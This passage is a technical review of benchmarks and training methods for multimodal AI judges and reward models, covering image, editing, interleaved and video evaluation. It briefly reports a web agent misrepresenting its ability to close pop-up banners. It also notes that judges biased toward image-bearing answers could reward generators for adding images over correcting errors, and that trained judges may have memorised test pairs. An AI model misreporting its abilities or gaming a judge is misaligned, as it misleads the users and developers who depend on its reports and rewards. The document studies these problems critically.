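| GPT-4V | 0.299 | 0.435 | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Gemini | 0.108 | 0.120 | 75.8% | 78.5% |

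The 0.435 is GPT-4V's result. All three text-only models scored answers less accurately with a description than without one. The description helped them in only 3 of 12 comparisons when pairs with ties and rankings are also counted. The labels for these models may have been swapped in the table. Correcting that would bring the table closer to the text, but the 0.435 would still be GPT-4V's result.

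The experiment therefore doesn't show that a text-only model with a good description can replace a multimodal judge. The caption test by Ge and colleagues is better evidence that it can.

### Screen recordings of web agents

Anupam and colleagues conclude in BrowserArena that visual input can also make a judge less reliable. When they removed the screen recordings and gave GPT-4o only the agents' text logs, its agreement with users rose from 68% to 79%. With only the recordings, agreement fell to 48%, although GPT-4o reported more confidence in its verdicts.

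With at most 25 tasks, the rise from 68% to 79% amounts to two or three verdicts, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the logs may have contained most of what users cared about, while the animated recordings were harder to follow.

Dropping the recordings has a drawback that this comparison doesn't measure. One of the agents used DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, and the researchers found that the agent consistently misrepresented its ability to close pop-up banners. A judge that reads only the agent's log would have little chance of noticing. The recording provides the evidence for this kind of error, even if including it lowers agreement on an average task.

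### Removing or replacing one input at a time

Lee and colleagues tested more systematically how sensitive judges are to the image, using a benchmark they presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. It has 1,804 items with images from 29 existing datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new questions for the images, and twelve annotators rejected any that could be answered without seeing the image. In Chen and colleagues' material, by contrast, the text alone was often enough.

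A judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, first with the original inputs and then after one of nine changes. Five of them should lower the score:

- a black image in place of the real one
- an empty question
- a black image and an empty question together
- a question from another item
- an image from another item

The other four should not change the verdict. They add a description of the image to the question, add an unrelated image to a text-only question, alter the image's appearance, or write the question or a keyword on the image.

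If y is the original score and y′ the new one, the measure for the first group, called Bias-Deviation, is the average of

max(y − y′, 0) / (y − 1)

over items with an original score above 1. It is the share of the possible drop that the judge actually made. For a fall from 9 to 3, it is 6/8 = 0.75. The measure for harmless changes, Bias-Conformity, is the average of

1 − |y − y′| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

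so a shift from 9 to 7 gives 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Higher is better on both.

A judge that gives every answer the same score (above 1) gets 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second. One that picks scores at random gets about 0.30 and 0.53. Lee and colleagues also average all nine results, and the judge that always gives the same score would get 4/9, or 0.44, on that average. The lowest average among the real judges is 0.54, only about 0.10 higher.

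The table shows eight of the judges. The last column is the mean for the four harmless changes.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | No question | Unrelated question | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
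| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Nearly every judge lowers its score when the answer belongs to a different question, but many don't when it belongs to a different image. The averages across all judges are 0.98 for the wrong question and 0.52 for the wrong image. The difference is largest for some strong models. Given a black image, GPT-5.1 lowered its score by only 19% of the possible drop, or about 1.5 points for an answer that had scored 9.

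In one case, the researchers replaced a financial report with a picture of elephants, although the question required a calculation from the report's figures. The judge correctly identified the picture as unrelated but made the mistake of treating this as unimportant, and assessed only whether the answer was consistent with itself.

Part of the low sensitivity comes from requiring a score when no score makes sense. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test with an option to decline, GPT-5 mini declined 87% of the items with neither image nor question and 52% of those without a question. But it declined only 9% of the items with a black image, and its sensitivity on the rest stayed at 0.12. Even with the option to decline, the judge still scored most answers about an image it couldn't see, which is the most worrying result.

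The results for harmless changes are less clear. Some of the altered images are mirrored or upside down, which changes the correct answer to a question about left and right. Judges also vary from run to run, which accounts for part of each shift. LLaVA-Critic 72B gave identical scores in every run, which probably helps explain why it looks so stable. But stability alone means little, because the same model barely reacted to a missing or unrelated image.

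Instructions can make a judge more sensitive to the image but less reliable in other ways. When Lee and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to inspect the question, the image and the answer in turn, its sensitivity to a black image rose from 0.11 to 0.37 and to an unrelated image from 0.18 to 0.40. However, its sensitivity to an unrelated question fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.85, and its stability under harmless changes fell from 0.92 to 0.89.

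### Favouring answers that contain images

A judge can also give too much weight to images when they are part of the answer. Hu and colleagues measured this on the reasoning pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 where only one solution contains images. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the better solution contained images, but only 38.9% when it was text only, a gap of 49.3 points. The gap was 36.0 points for Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B and 27.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

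Hu and colleagues highlight gaps of 27.7 to 49.3 points, but some judges fell outside that range. Gemini 3 Pro's gap was 17.9 points, and GPT-4.1's, calculated from the paper's detailed results, was about 73. They also attribute a strong bias to all the judges, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B had almost no gap, because it was right on only about 43% of the pairs of either kind.

Images can be useful in a solution, for instance by marking the path through a maze. But GPT-4.1 preferred the solution with images in 85% of the pairs where that solution was better and in 88% of those where it was worse, so its choice hardly depended on the quality of the reasoning. A model trained on such puzzles with GPT-4.1 as its judge would get a higher reward for adding an image than for correcting a wrong answer.

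## Judging generated images and answers that mix text with images

When a user asks for an image, such as a poster or a photograph with the car repainted, the judge has to decide which of two pictures is better. There is seldom an answer key, because many different pictures would satisfy the same request. The judge also has to weigh competing criteria. A good picture has to match the prompt and look right, and an edited one also has to preserve whatever the user did not ask to change.

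Suppose a user wants a parked car turned red. Editor A makes the car perfectly red but alters the buildings behind it. Editor B leaves the street alone, but the red is patchy. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, trained judges that make this trade-off explicit. The judge writes criteria for the request, gives them weights w that add up to 1, scores each image from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and prefers the image with the higher total:

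S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Say A scores 4 for the colour change, 2 for preservation and 3 for quality, and B scores 3, 4 and 3. B wins by 3.3 to 3.2 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but A wins by 3.4 to 3.2 with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

### MJ-Bench: one planted difference at a time

An early test of judges for generated images avoided this problem by using pairs in which one image is worse in one respect that people can check. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-Bench*, covered four perspectives:

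- **Alignment.** One image gets an object, attribute, action, position or number in the prompt wrong.
- **Safety.** One image is violent, disgusting or sexual. For some pairs, the researchers removed the most toxic words from a prompt and generated an image from each version.
- **Quality.** One image is blurred or has a distorted face, hand or object.
- **Bias.** The judge rates how likely it is that a pictured person has a given occupation or field of study. The ratings should not change with the person's age, race or gender.

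The researchers tested vision-language models alongside small scoring models, such as PickScore and HPS v2.1, trained on people's choices between generated images. Each cell below gives accuracy first with ties counted as errors, then with ties left out.

| Judge | Alignment | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% / 62.5% | 97.6% / 98.7% | 35.3% / 100% |
| GPT-4V | 66.1% / 67.0% | 90.4% / 96.5% | 26.5% / 97.6% |
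| Gemini Ultra | 67.2% / 69.0% | 55.7% / 96.7% | 13.1% / 95.1% |
| PickScore | 58.8% / 64.6% | 83.8% / 89.6% | 37.2% / 42.2% |
| HPS v2.1 | 47.3% / 70.1% | 67.3% / 93.5% | 18.8% / 41.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 31.3% / 62.7% | 45.8% / 73.2% | 15.2% / 40.9% |

Chen, Du and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is the best judge on average. They also find that the small scoring models beat open vision-language models on alignment and quality, while vision-language models do better on safety and bias.

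Much of this depends on how ties are counted. Leaving them out shrinks PickScore's lead over LLaVA-1.6 7B on alignment from 27.5 points to 1.9, although its lead on quality remains large. On safety, GPT-4o never preferred the unsafe image, but it called a tie on about 65% of the pairs. Small differences deserve little trust, because some of the published figures can't be right. For example, Claude 3 Opus scores 57.1% on alignment when ties count as errors and 55.9% when they are left out, but leaving out errors can't lower accuracy.

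The bias test has a similar weakness. It scores judges by how often their ratings are nearly equal, so a judge that rated everyone the same would score 100%. LLaVA-1.5 7B came first with 83.7%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

The researchers then used six judges to fine-tune an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and asked people to rank the results. Fine-tuning with HPS v2.1 gave the best average rank for alignment (2.35, against 2.50 for GPT-4o), and fine-tuning with Gemini Ultra gave the best for safety. Gemini Ultra had rated most safety pairs as ties, so the benchmark results only loosely match the human rankings.

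### The three image-making tasks of Multimodal RewardBench 2

Hu and colleagues released Multimodal RewardBench 2 in December 2025 and presented it at CVPR 2026. Besides a reasoning task, it has three tasks whose answers contain generated images, each with 1,000 preference pairs.

In the text-to-image task, both pictures come from the same prompt. In one pair, people preferred GPT-Image-1's picture because the one by FLUX, an open model, lacked the railway underpass specified in the prompt.

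The editing task gives the judge one to three original images, an instruction and two edited versions. It includes 178 edits that combine several images and 114 that depend heavily on lettering, such as turning a product photograph into a poster.

Interleaved answers mix text and pictures, as in an illustrated story or a how-to guide. The pictures have to match the text and one another. For example, a character should keep the same face throughout. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash Image often produced the wrong number of pictures, so Hu and colleagues also built agents in which a language model writes the text and calls an image generator.

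### Nine judges choose the pairs, three people label them

Before paying annotators, the researchers removed easy pairs. Nine models judged every pair in both orders: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, three sizes of Gemma 3, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The researchers removed a pair if at least 90% of its 18 verdicts (17 or more) were the same. Unlike the VL-RewardBench filter, this one doesn't depend on whether the verdicts are right, so it doesn't specifically select pairs that the models get wrong.

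Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair without knowing which models had made the images. They first graded each answer on separate criteria, such as faithfulness to the instruction and image quality, then gave an overall preference. Hu and colleagues say the preference scale has seven points, but their appendix lists six options. They count ratings of 1 and 2 as a preference for B, 3 and 4 as ties, and 5 to 7 as a preference for A. This grouping is symmetrical only if the scale has six points.

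The researchers dropped a pair if its ratings differed by more than four points, if their average fell between 3 and 4, or if the majority called it a tie. About half of the 5,900 annotated pairs remained, and the researchers used the majority preference as the label for each.

### Scores

| Judge | Helped filter the pairs | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
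| GPT-5 | Yes | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 65.8% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | No | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Yes | 50.4% | 57.1% | 48.4% |

Each task has 1,000 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of up to about 3 points. GPT-4o was still a common evaluator in image benchmarks at the time, but Hu and colleagues consider it no longer suitable for judging the best models.

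Older specialised measures did worse on text-to-image pairs. CLIPScore reached 51.0%, ImageReward 54.0% and PickScore 58.6%, while the newer HPSv3 reached 60.2%. On MJ-Bench's blurred and distorted images, PickScore had been right almost 90% of the time when it didn't call a tie. One likely reason for the drop is that several of these measures were trained on images from much older generators, whose faults were cruder. EditReward, a more recent reward model for editing, did better, scoring 67.2% on edits of a single image, compared with 57.8% for the model it was built on and 66.4% for Qwen3-VL 32B.

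Judges are most accurate where the request comes closest to having a single correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 84.6% of edits that depend on lettering, where a judge can check whether the words are there and correctly spelt, but on only 68.5% of edits that combine several images.

### Two pictures from the same model

About 57% of the pairs in these three tasks contain two outputs of the same model. Judges find them harder.

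| Judge and task | Same model | Different models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, interleaved | 69.4% | 82.1% | 12.7 points |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, text-to-image | 59.1% | 71.0% | 11.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text-to-image | 70.4% | 79.7% | 9.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, editing | 71.0% | 79.3% | 8.3 points |
| GPT-5, editing | 71.7% | 76.2% | 4.5 points |

Hu and colleagues give the largest gap as 12 points in their introduction and 12.7 in their table. They attribute it to differences in ability, since two models usually differ more than two attempts by one model. A judge could also gain from recognizing a model's style, which helps only when the two images come from different models. GPT-Image-1 won 60.4% of its text-to-image comparisons and FLUX 36.8%, so a judge that favoured the look of GPT-Image-1 would often be right without checking the prompt.

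The same-model column is more relevant to developers who want a reward model, because reinforcement learning compares several outputs from the model being trained. The other column is closer to the task of ranking different image generators.

### What 95.6% agreement means

Annotators agreed with one another on 95.6% of their judgments of the final pairs, excluding ties. If all three expressed a preference on every pair, that rate means they split two to one on about 7% of pairs. Hu and colleagues compare this agreement with the judges' lower scores, and by that comparison even Gemini 3 Pro looks about 20 points worse than people.

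That comparison is unfair to the judges. Pairs were discarded when the annotators' own votes showed strong disagreement or no clear winner. If agreement on the discarded half had been 60%, for instance, the rate over all annotated pairs would be about 78%. Reviewers at the annotation company also re-examined disagreements and corrected some ratings, so the three votes were not fully independent. A fair human score would come from annotators who had no part in the selection.

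The selection makes the labels more reliable, so when a judge gets one of these pairs wrong, a doubtful label is less likely to be the cause than it would be with an unselected set of images.

### Did the filter favour Gemini 3 Pro?

Unlike Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped choose the pairs they were later tested on, which could put them at a disadvantage. The judges that did the filtering almost always voted with the majority on the discarded pairs, and the majority was presumably nearly always right about such easy cases. The filter therefore removed pairs that these judges were almost certain to get right, while an outside judge might have missed a few of them.

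Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of all pairs, and the filter removes 30% of the pairs. If the judge used in the filter was right on 98% of the removed pairs and the other judge on 95%, they score 72.3% and 73.6% on the rest. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by 1.1 points on editing, 2.0 on interleaved answers and 3.9 on text-to-image. A 1.3-point difference from filtering could account for the lead on editing but not the lead on text-to-image.

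Hu and colleagues accept that a filter can introduce bias, but reply that theirs removes only near-trivial pairs because it uses nine varied judges and a 90% threshold. Their reply has some support, because a judge that always picks the first picture votes once for each side, and two such judges would be enough to keep every pair in the benchmark. Still, removing only trivial pairs can shift scores by a point or so if judges differ in how often they get those pairs right. Testing Gemini 3 Pro on a sample of the discarded pairs would measure the effect.

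### Scores from 2026

The filter used none of the judges below. The scores for *MJ1* date from March 2026, and Kan and colleagues reported the others in August.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ1, built on Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | 80.2% | 78.1% | 73.5% |
| RubricRM 9B, a separate model for each task | 72.0% | 75.4% | – |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 72.7% | 73.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 71.7% | – |
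| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 68.5% | – |

Small models trained as judges now match or beat much larger general models on these tasks. MJ1 beats Gemini 3 Pro at judging text-to-image generation and image editing but trails it on interleaved answers, the one task with no dedicated examples in MJ1's training data.

GPT-5.4 scored lower than the older GPT-5, which suggests that helping with the filter did not lower a model's score much. But the prompts may have differed, and the test set-up can change scores by several points. For example, Qwen3-VL 235B scored 62.0% on text-to-image in the original study and 66.6% in the new one. Kan and colleagues also list Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4% and 74.9%, the same figures first published for Gemini 3 Pro, so these are probably the older model's results.

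A judge can score higher on a different set of edits without having improved. In *GEditBench v2* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro reaches 87.1%, 12 points above its editing score here. Its accuracy varies with the type of edit, from 96.7% on edits that translate text within an image to 76.3% on those that turn a line drawing into a picture.

### Following the instruction, preserving the rest

*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,251 pairs of image edits that tests each criterion separately, because an overall preference can't show which criterion a judge got wrong. To imitate reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled varied outputs from the same editing model, adding outputs from other models for harder tasks. They kept a pair only if all five experts agreed on it.

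| Judge | Following the instruction | Preserving the original | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 60.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B with reasoning | 79.6% | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.7% | 48.5% | 53.4% |
| EditReward, scoring singly | 55.2% | – | 63.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of the judges tested, 74.3%, but it was far better at checking whether an edit followed the instruction than at detecting unwanted changes. A generator trained with such a judge could learn to make the requested change while damaging the background. EditReward was much weaker than Gemini at judging whether instructions were followed, but better at judging visual quality.

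The scores below 50% may come from ties rather than a preference for the worse image. The general-purpose judges probably scored the images separately, in which case equal scores would count as errors. The visual quality figures also have a margin of error of about 8 points, because the percentages imply only about 148 pairs.

### Video

Most work on video still tests how well judges assess written answers. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,563 preference pairs, each with a prompt that includes a video and two written answers. The pairs cover long descriptions, short questions about what is visible, specialist knowledge, reasoning and safety.

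Except in the description and safety categories, the researchers removed questions that a strong model could answer without the video and questions that Qwen2-VL 7B answered correctly with it. People labelled the description and safety pairs. Labels for the rest came from answer keys, and annotators checked the reasoning in the knowledge and reasoning answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 28 judges at 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 63.2% and the open LLaVA-Critic 72B at 63.0%. GPT-4o scored 57.0%. The top three are nearly tied because of the safety pairs, on which LLaVA-Critic scored 88.0%, Claude 82.9% and Gemini 62.7%. Without those pairs, Gemini leads with 63.9%, against 57.5% for Claude and 55.8% for LLaVA-Critic.

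LLaVA-Critic 72B scored 52.0% with a single frame and 63.0% with 64, so it did use the video.

*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) criticizes this benchmark for its short answers, which average 104 tokens (words or parts of words), and for showing each judge a pair only once, which allows position bias. The second criticism is only partly fair, because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the answers.

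Judges of generated videos need a different test. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that VideoGen-RewardBench has about 26,500 pairs of generated videos, which people ranked on several criteria. A score on VideoRewardBench measures how well a judge checks written claims about a video, so it is little evidence of whether the judge would notice a visual error in a generated one, such as a hand that gains a finger halfway through.

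## What raises a judge's score: reasoning steps, repeated votes and training

Developers can try to improve a judge by having it reason longer, asking it the same question several times, or training it on examples of judging. Training has produced by far the largest gains. In 2024, GPT-4o beat Qwen2-VL 7B by more than 37 points on VL-RewardBench, but several trained models with about 7 billion parameters now score well above GPT-4o. These models have gained much less on other benchmarks, so part of their improvement on VL-RewardBench may not reflect better judging.

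### Written reasoning

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V judge in three steps. This reduced hallucinations, but the correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.557 to 0.299. GPT-4V reached the same correlation on a smaller sample without seeing the image. The standard prompt already asked for an analysis, so the result is evidence against a longer chain, not against reasoning in general. Early mistakes may have carried over into the final scores.

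Developers have since trained models to reason before answering. Xiong and colleagues tested InternVL3.5, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and the separate reasoning and standard versions of Qwen3-VL. Reasoning improved the 8-billion-parameter judges on every measure in Multi-Crit but added little for larger ones. It helped more with judging answers to reasoning problems than with judging open-ended answers.

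On M-JudgeBench, reasoning raised GPT-5's overall accuracy from 53.9% to 56.6% and that of GLM-4.5V, a large open model, from 49.0% to 52.8%. GPT-5's gain came entirely from the 960 pairs that set a correct answer with no reasoning against a flawed chain of reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 9.1% to 20.6% on those pairs and fell slightly on the others. More than half of GLM-4.5V's gain came from noticing planted slips such as misspellings. Reasoning also made GLM-4.5V more biased towards longer solutions. When one solution was much longer than the other, it picked the longer one 68% of the time, up from 59%.

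Zhang and colleagues, who built BaseReward, made a more direct comparison by training two kinds of generative judge on the same preference data. One writes only "1" or "2", and the other reasons at length before answering. The figures are averages over each benchmark's categories.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench without social bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 73.1% | 69.3% | 68.3% |
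| Long reasoning | 64.1% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| Long reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 82.2% | 79.3% |

Before reinforcement learning, reasoning lowered the score on VL-RewardBench. On Multimodal RewardBench, it helped almost only with the social-bias pairs. The large gain came after reinforcement learning, but the verdict-only judge wasn't trained that way, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain depends on the written reasoning.

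The evidence from text is more favourable to reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning raised the accuracy of language-model judges by 10.5 points. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised it by only 4.5 points and took 4.5 times as much computation.

### Repeated votes

If a judge's verdict varies from run to run, a developer can ask several times and take the majority. Suppose the judge has a probability p of being right about a pair each time, and the votes are independent. The majority of three votes is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

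P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.6, a majority of three votes is correct with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%. For p = 0.4, the probability is 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2%. With five votes, the figures are 68.3% and 31.7%. Voting therefore makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, whether it is right or wrong, and has no effect when p is exactly 0.5.

Li and colleagues collected between one and nine votes per pair on VL-RewardBench, with the answers in random order. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, while GPT-4o-mini's average barely changed. Between one vote and five, Qwen2-VL 72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo 72B lost 2.6. Both models score below 50% on general requests and hallucination, so the formula predicts that more votes will lower their accuracy there.

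It also predicts much larger changes. If GPT-4o had a 60.3% chance of being right on every pair, seven votes would bring it to almost 72%. GPT-4o gained only 2.4 points, presumably because it gives the same verdict nearly every time on most pairs. Li and colleagues used settings that leave little randomness in the output. The observed changes are small enough for chance to matter, since changing six verdicts on the general requests would move the macro average by a point.

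Most of VL-RewardBench consists of pairs that mislead small models, so the losses don't show that voting makes open judges worse on ordinary material. The judge in the earlier example is right on 75% of a mixed pool but only 15% of the misleading pairs in it. Five votes would raise its accuracy on the whole pool to 80% and lower its accuracy on the misleading pairs to 3%.

Different models may make different mistakes, so combining them can help where repeating one model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues averaged the rewards of two scalar models, built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. On VL-RewardBench, each model scored 79.9% alone, and together they scored 83.4%. On Multimodal RewardBench, they scored 72.6% and 66.7% alone and 71.5% together, so adding the weaker model lowered the stronger one's score.

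### Learning from another judge's verdicts

LLaVA-Critic is LLaVA-OneVision trained further as a judge. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaVA-Critic's training set as 113,000 examples, each with an image, a request and one or more answers. GPT-4o supplied scores and rankings, often with explanations. The model learns to reproduce these judgements as text, including GPT-4o's mistakes.

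On VL-RewardBench, LLaVA-Critic's training raised accuracy by 14.7 points for the version that scores answers one at a time and by 9.2 points for the version that compares them. The untrained model scored 11.8 points below the 50% expected from random guessing. Most of the improvement could therefore come from no longer sharing the errors of the models used to filter the benchmark's examples.

### How the scalar models are built

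Three models with 7 billion parameters show how developers have built on the basic scalar design.

*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* averages the model's internal representations of all tokens and uses a new layer to convert that average into a score. Training adjusts only the language model and this layer, not the parts that process images. The training data combine public preference pairs with new ones, in which the rejected answer comes from the original model. The developers used GPT-4o or an automatic check against the correct solution to choose which answers to reject. They also removed pairs whose chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that the model would not learn to equate length with quality.

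Skywork-VL Reward is built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B and computes its score from the representation after the answer's last token. Wang and colleagues first trained a provisional reward model to clean the data. When that model gave a chosen answer a low score, or scored the two answers almost equally, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen answer. The final set has about 190,000 pairs, including about 50,000 on mathematics and science that were collected in-house.

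BaseReward uses the same starting model but a two-layer output with a nonlinear function between the layers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this raised the macro average on VL-RewardBench from 70.3% to 75.6%, while three or more layers did worse than two. Its training set was also far larger, at 2.8 million pairs. Text-only pairs were surprisingly useful. Training on 65,000 text-only pairs from the Tulu-3 set gave 70.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 65.3% for 83,000 pairs with images from RLAIF-V.

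These models score each answer in a separate pass. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, put all the answers into one input and score them in a single pass. For scores s₁ to s_N, where s_c belongs to the chosen answer, the loss is

loss = −log( e^(s_c) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_N)) )

With two answers, this training loss equals the usual loss for a preference pair. The answers share an input, so the model can compare them while scoring. Yang and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter model beats larger reward models on six benchmarks.

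### Reinforcement learning for generative judges

A judge that writes its reasoning can also learn from whether its verdicts are right. Wu and colleagues trained MT-RL-Judge this way, on six datasets of images with human labels. For each item, the model writes several analyses with verdicts. A verdict earns

R = (1 − α) × R_correct + α × R_format

where R_correct is 1 if the verdict matches the label, R_format is 1 if the output has the required structure, and both are otherwise 0. Training makes an output more likely if its reward is above the average for that item, and less likely if it is below.

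Suppose α is 0.1 and the model writes eight well-formatted verdicts, five of them right. The right ones earn 1 and the wrong ones 0.1, so the average reward is 0.66. Training then favours the reasoning behind the right verdicts, although nobody has checked that reasoning.

MT-RL-Judge averaged a macro-F1 of 79.7 on the six datasets, compared with 67.3 for the untrained model. A model trained to reproduce the same labels directly averaged 79.9, so reinforcement learning had no overall advantage on familiar tasks. It did better when the judges had to compare two images, a format absent from their training. Besides the large difference in judging safety, the reinforcement-learning version scored 60.6 at matching images to prompts, against 55.8 for the directly trained model. The untrained model scored 59.4, so most of that gap came from direct training lowering the score.

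Chen, Yao and colleagues focused on the training examples for their M-Judger models. They used tree search, which explores many ways of continuing a solution from each step, to produce short and long solutions, both right and wrong. They then paired right solutions with wrong ones in every combination of lengths, so that length doesn't indicate which solution is right.

A Qwen3-VL 8B judge scored 50.8% on M-JudgeBench before training and 53.5% after training on public preference pairs. Adding new pairs to the training data gave 57.5%, and using the new pairs for reinforcement learning instead gave 62.4%. M-JudgeBench consists largely of the same kinds of pair as the new ones, so part of this gain comes from training on data that resembles the test.

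Reinforcement learning on images requires labelled multimodal examples, which are scarce. *MSRL* (2026) therefore trains a judge mainly on text, then adapts it to images with a much smaller multimodal set. Text-only pairs also helped BaseReward, which suggests that this approach can work.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

Each date below is the publication date of the paper that the VL-RewardBench score comes from. VL-RewardBench scores are overall accuracy because papers sort its pairs into categories differently, which makes their macro averages hard to compare. Multimodal RewardBench scores exclude the unpublished memes and, where necessary, are recalculated from category scores so that every pair counts equally.

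| Date | Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | GPT-4o | 65.8% | 72.8% |
| November 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| January 2025 | IXC-2.5-Reward 7B, scalar | 65.8% | 68.0% |
| May 2025 | Skywork-VL Reward 7B, scalar | 73.1% | – |
| May 2025 | R1-Reward 7B, generative | 71.9% | 82.2% |
| Late 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Late 2025 | BaseReward 7B, scalar | 82.2% | 72.8% |
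| March 2026 | Proxy-GRM, generative | 75.2% | 85.6% |
| March 2026 | M-Judger 8B, generative | 80.8% | 65.5% without social bias |
| October 2026 | Best model in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* | about 72.4% | – |

Proxy-GRM, from *Rationale Matters* (2026), writes its own evaluation criteria before giving a verdict.

Different models lead the two benchmarks. BaseReward has the highest score on VL-RewardBench but only ties GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues' table shows BaseReward 2 points ahead on Multimodal RewardBench because it gives GPT-4o's score as an unweighted average of the categories and BaseReward's as an average over all pairs. Chen, Yao and colleagues claim that M-Judger has the best results on all three of their benchmarks, but their table shows it scoring 65.5% on Multimodal RewardBench and R1-Reward scoring 80.1% on the same pairs.

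These results don't include current frontier models. The leaderboard on *VLRewardBench*, the project's official page, was last updated on 11 May 2025, before GPT-5 was released. The October 2026 paper still uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, as the strongest published comparison on VL-RewardBench.

Researchers have tested newer models as judges, but on other material. *VIABLE* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a benchmark on assistance for visually impaired people. *OSReward* (2026) tests whether 27 judges, including 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, can tell if an AI agent completed a task on a computer. The scores above therefore show that small trained judges beat the large general models of 2024 and early 2025, but not how they compare with today's models.

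General models have improved without any training by the benchmark researchers. Qwen2-VL 7B scored 28.3% on VL-RewardBench, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 48.0% and Qwen3-VL 8B scored 63.9%. The first score is artificially low because the researchers used Qwen2-VL 7B to help select the pairs, but the 16-point rise from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL suggests that a current frontier model could score well above GPT-4o.

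### Training data that overlaps with the test

Most of VL-RewardBench comes from public preference datasets that developers also use for training. Its general requests come from VLFeedback and WildVision, and its hallucination pairs come from POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. A model trained on all of RLAIF-V may have seen some of the test pairs with their answers.

| Model | Sources shared with VL-RewardBench | Check described |
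|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | WildVision, VLFeedback, RLAIF-V | None |
| Skywork-VL Reward | RLAIF-V | Duplicates between its own sources only |
| BaseReward | RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, RLHF-V | None |
| M-Judger | RLAIF-V, POVID | Overlapping questions removed |
| *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* | None of the prompts | Prompts and images compared |

Some scores are consistent with a model having memorized the test, though training data that share a source with the test don't prove that it did. IXC-2.5-Reward scored 84.7% on general requests, compared with 49.1% for GPT-4o, and had trained on both datasets that supplied those requests. Its developers instead attribute the high score to its numerical ratings, which distinguish between answers that other judges call equal. It scored only 62.5% on hallucination even though it had trained on RLAIF-V, so overlap doesn't guarantee a high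 score.

Skywork-VL Reward improved on Qwen2.5-VL 7B only in the categories built from public preference pairs. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 80.0% on hallucination and from 43.4% to 66.0% on general requests, but fell from 63.0% to 61.0% on reasoning. Li and colleagues made the reasoning pairs themselves, so those pairs appear in none of the older datasets, which may explain the difference. The filtering with small models may also explain it, because it lowered the starting scores on hallucination and general requests and left more room to improve.

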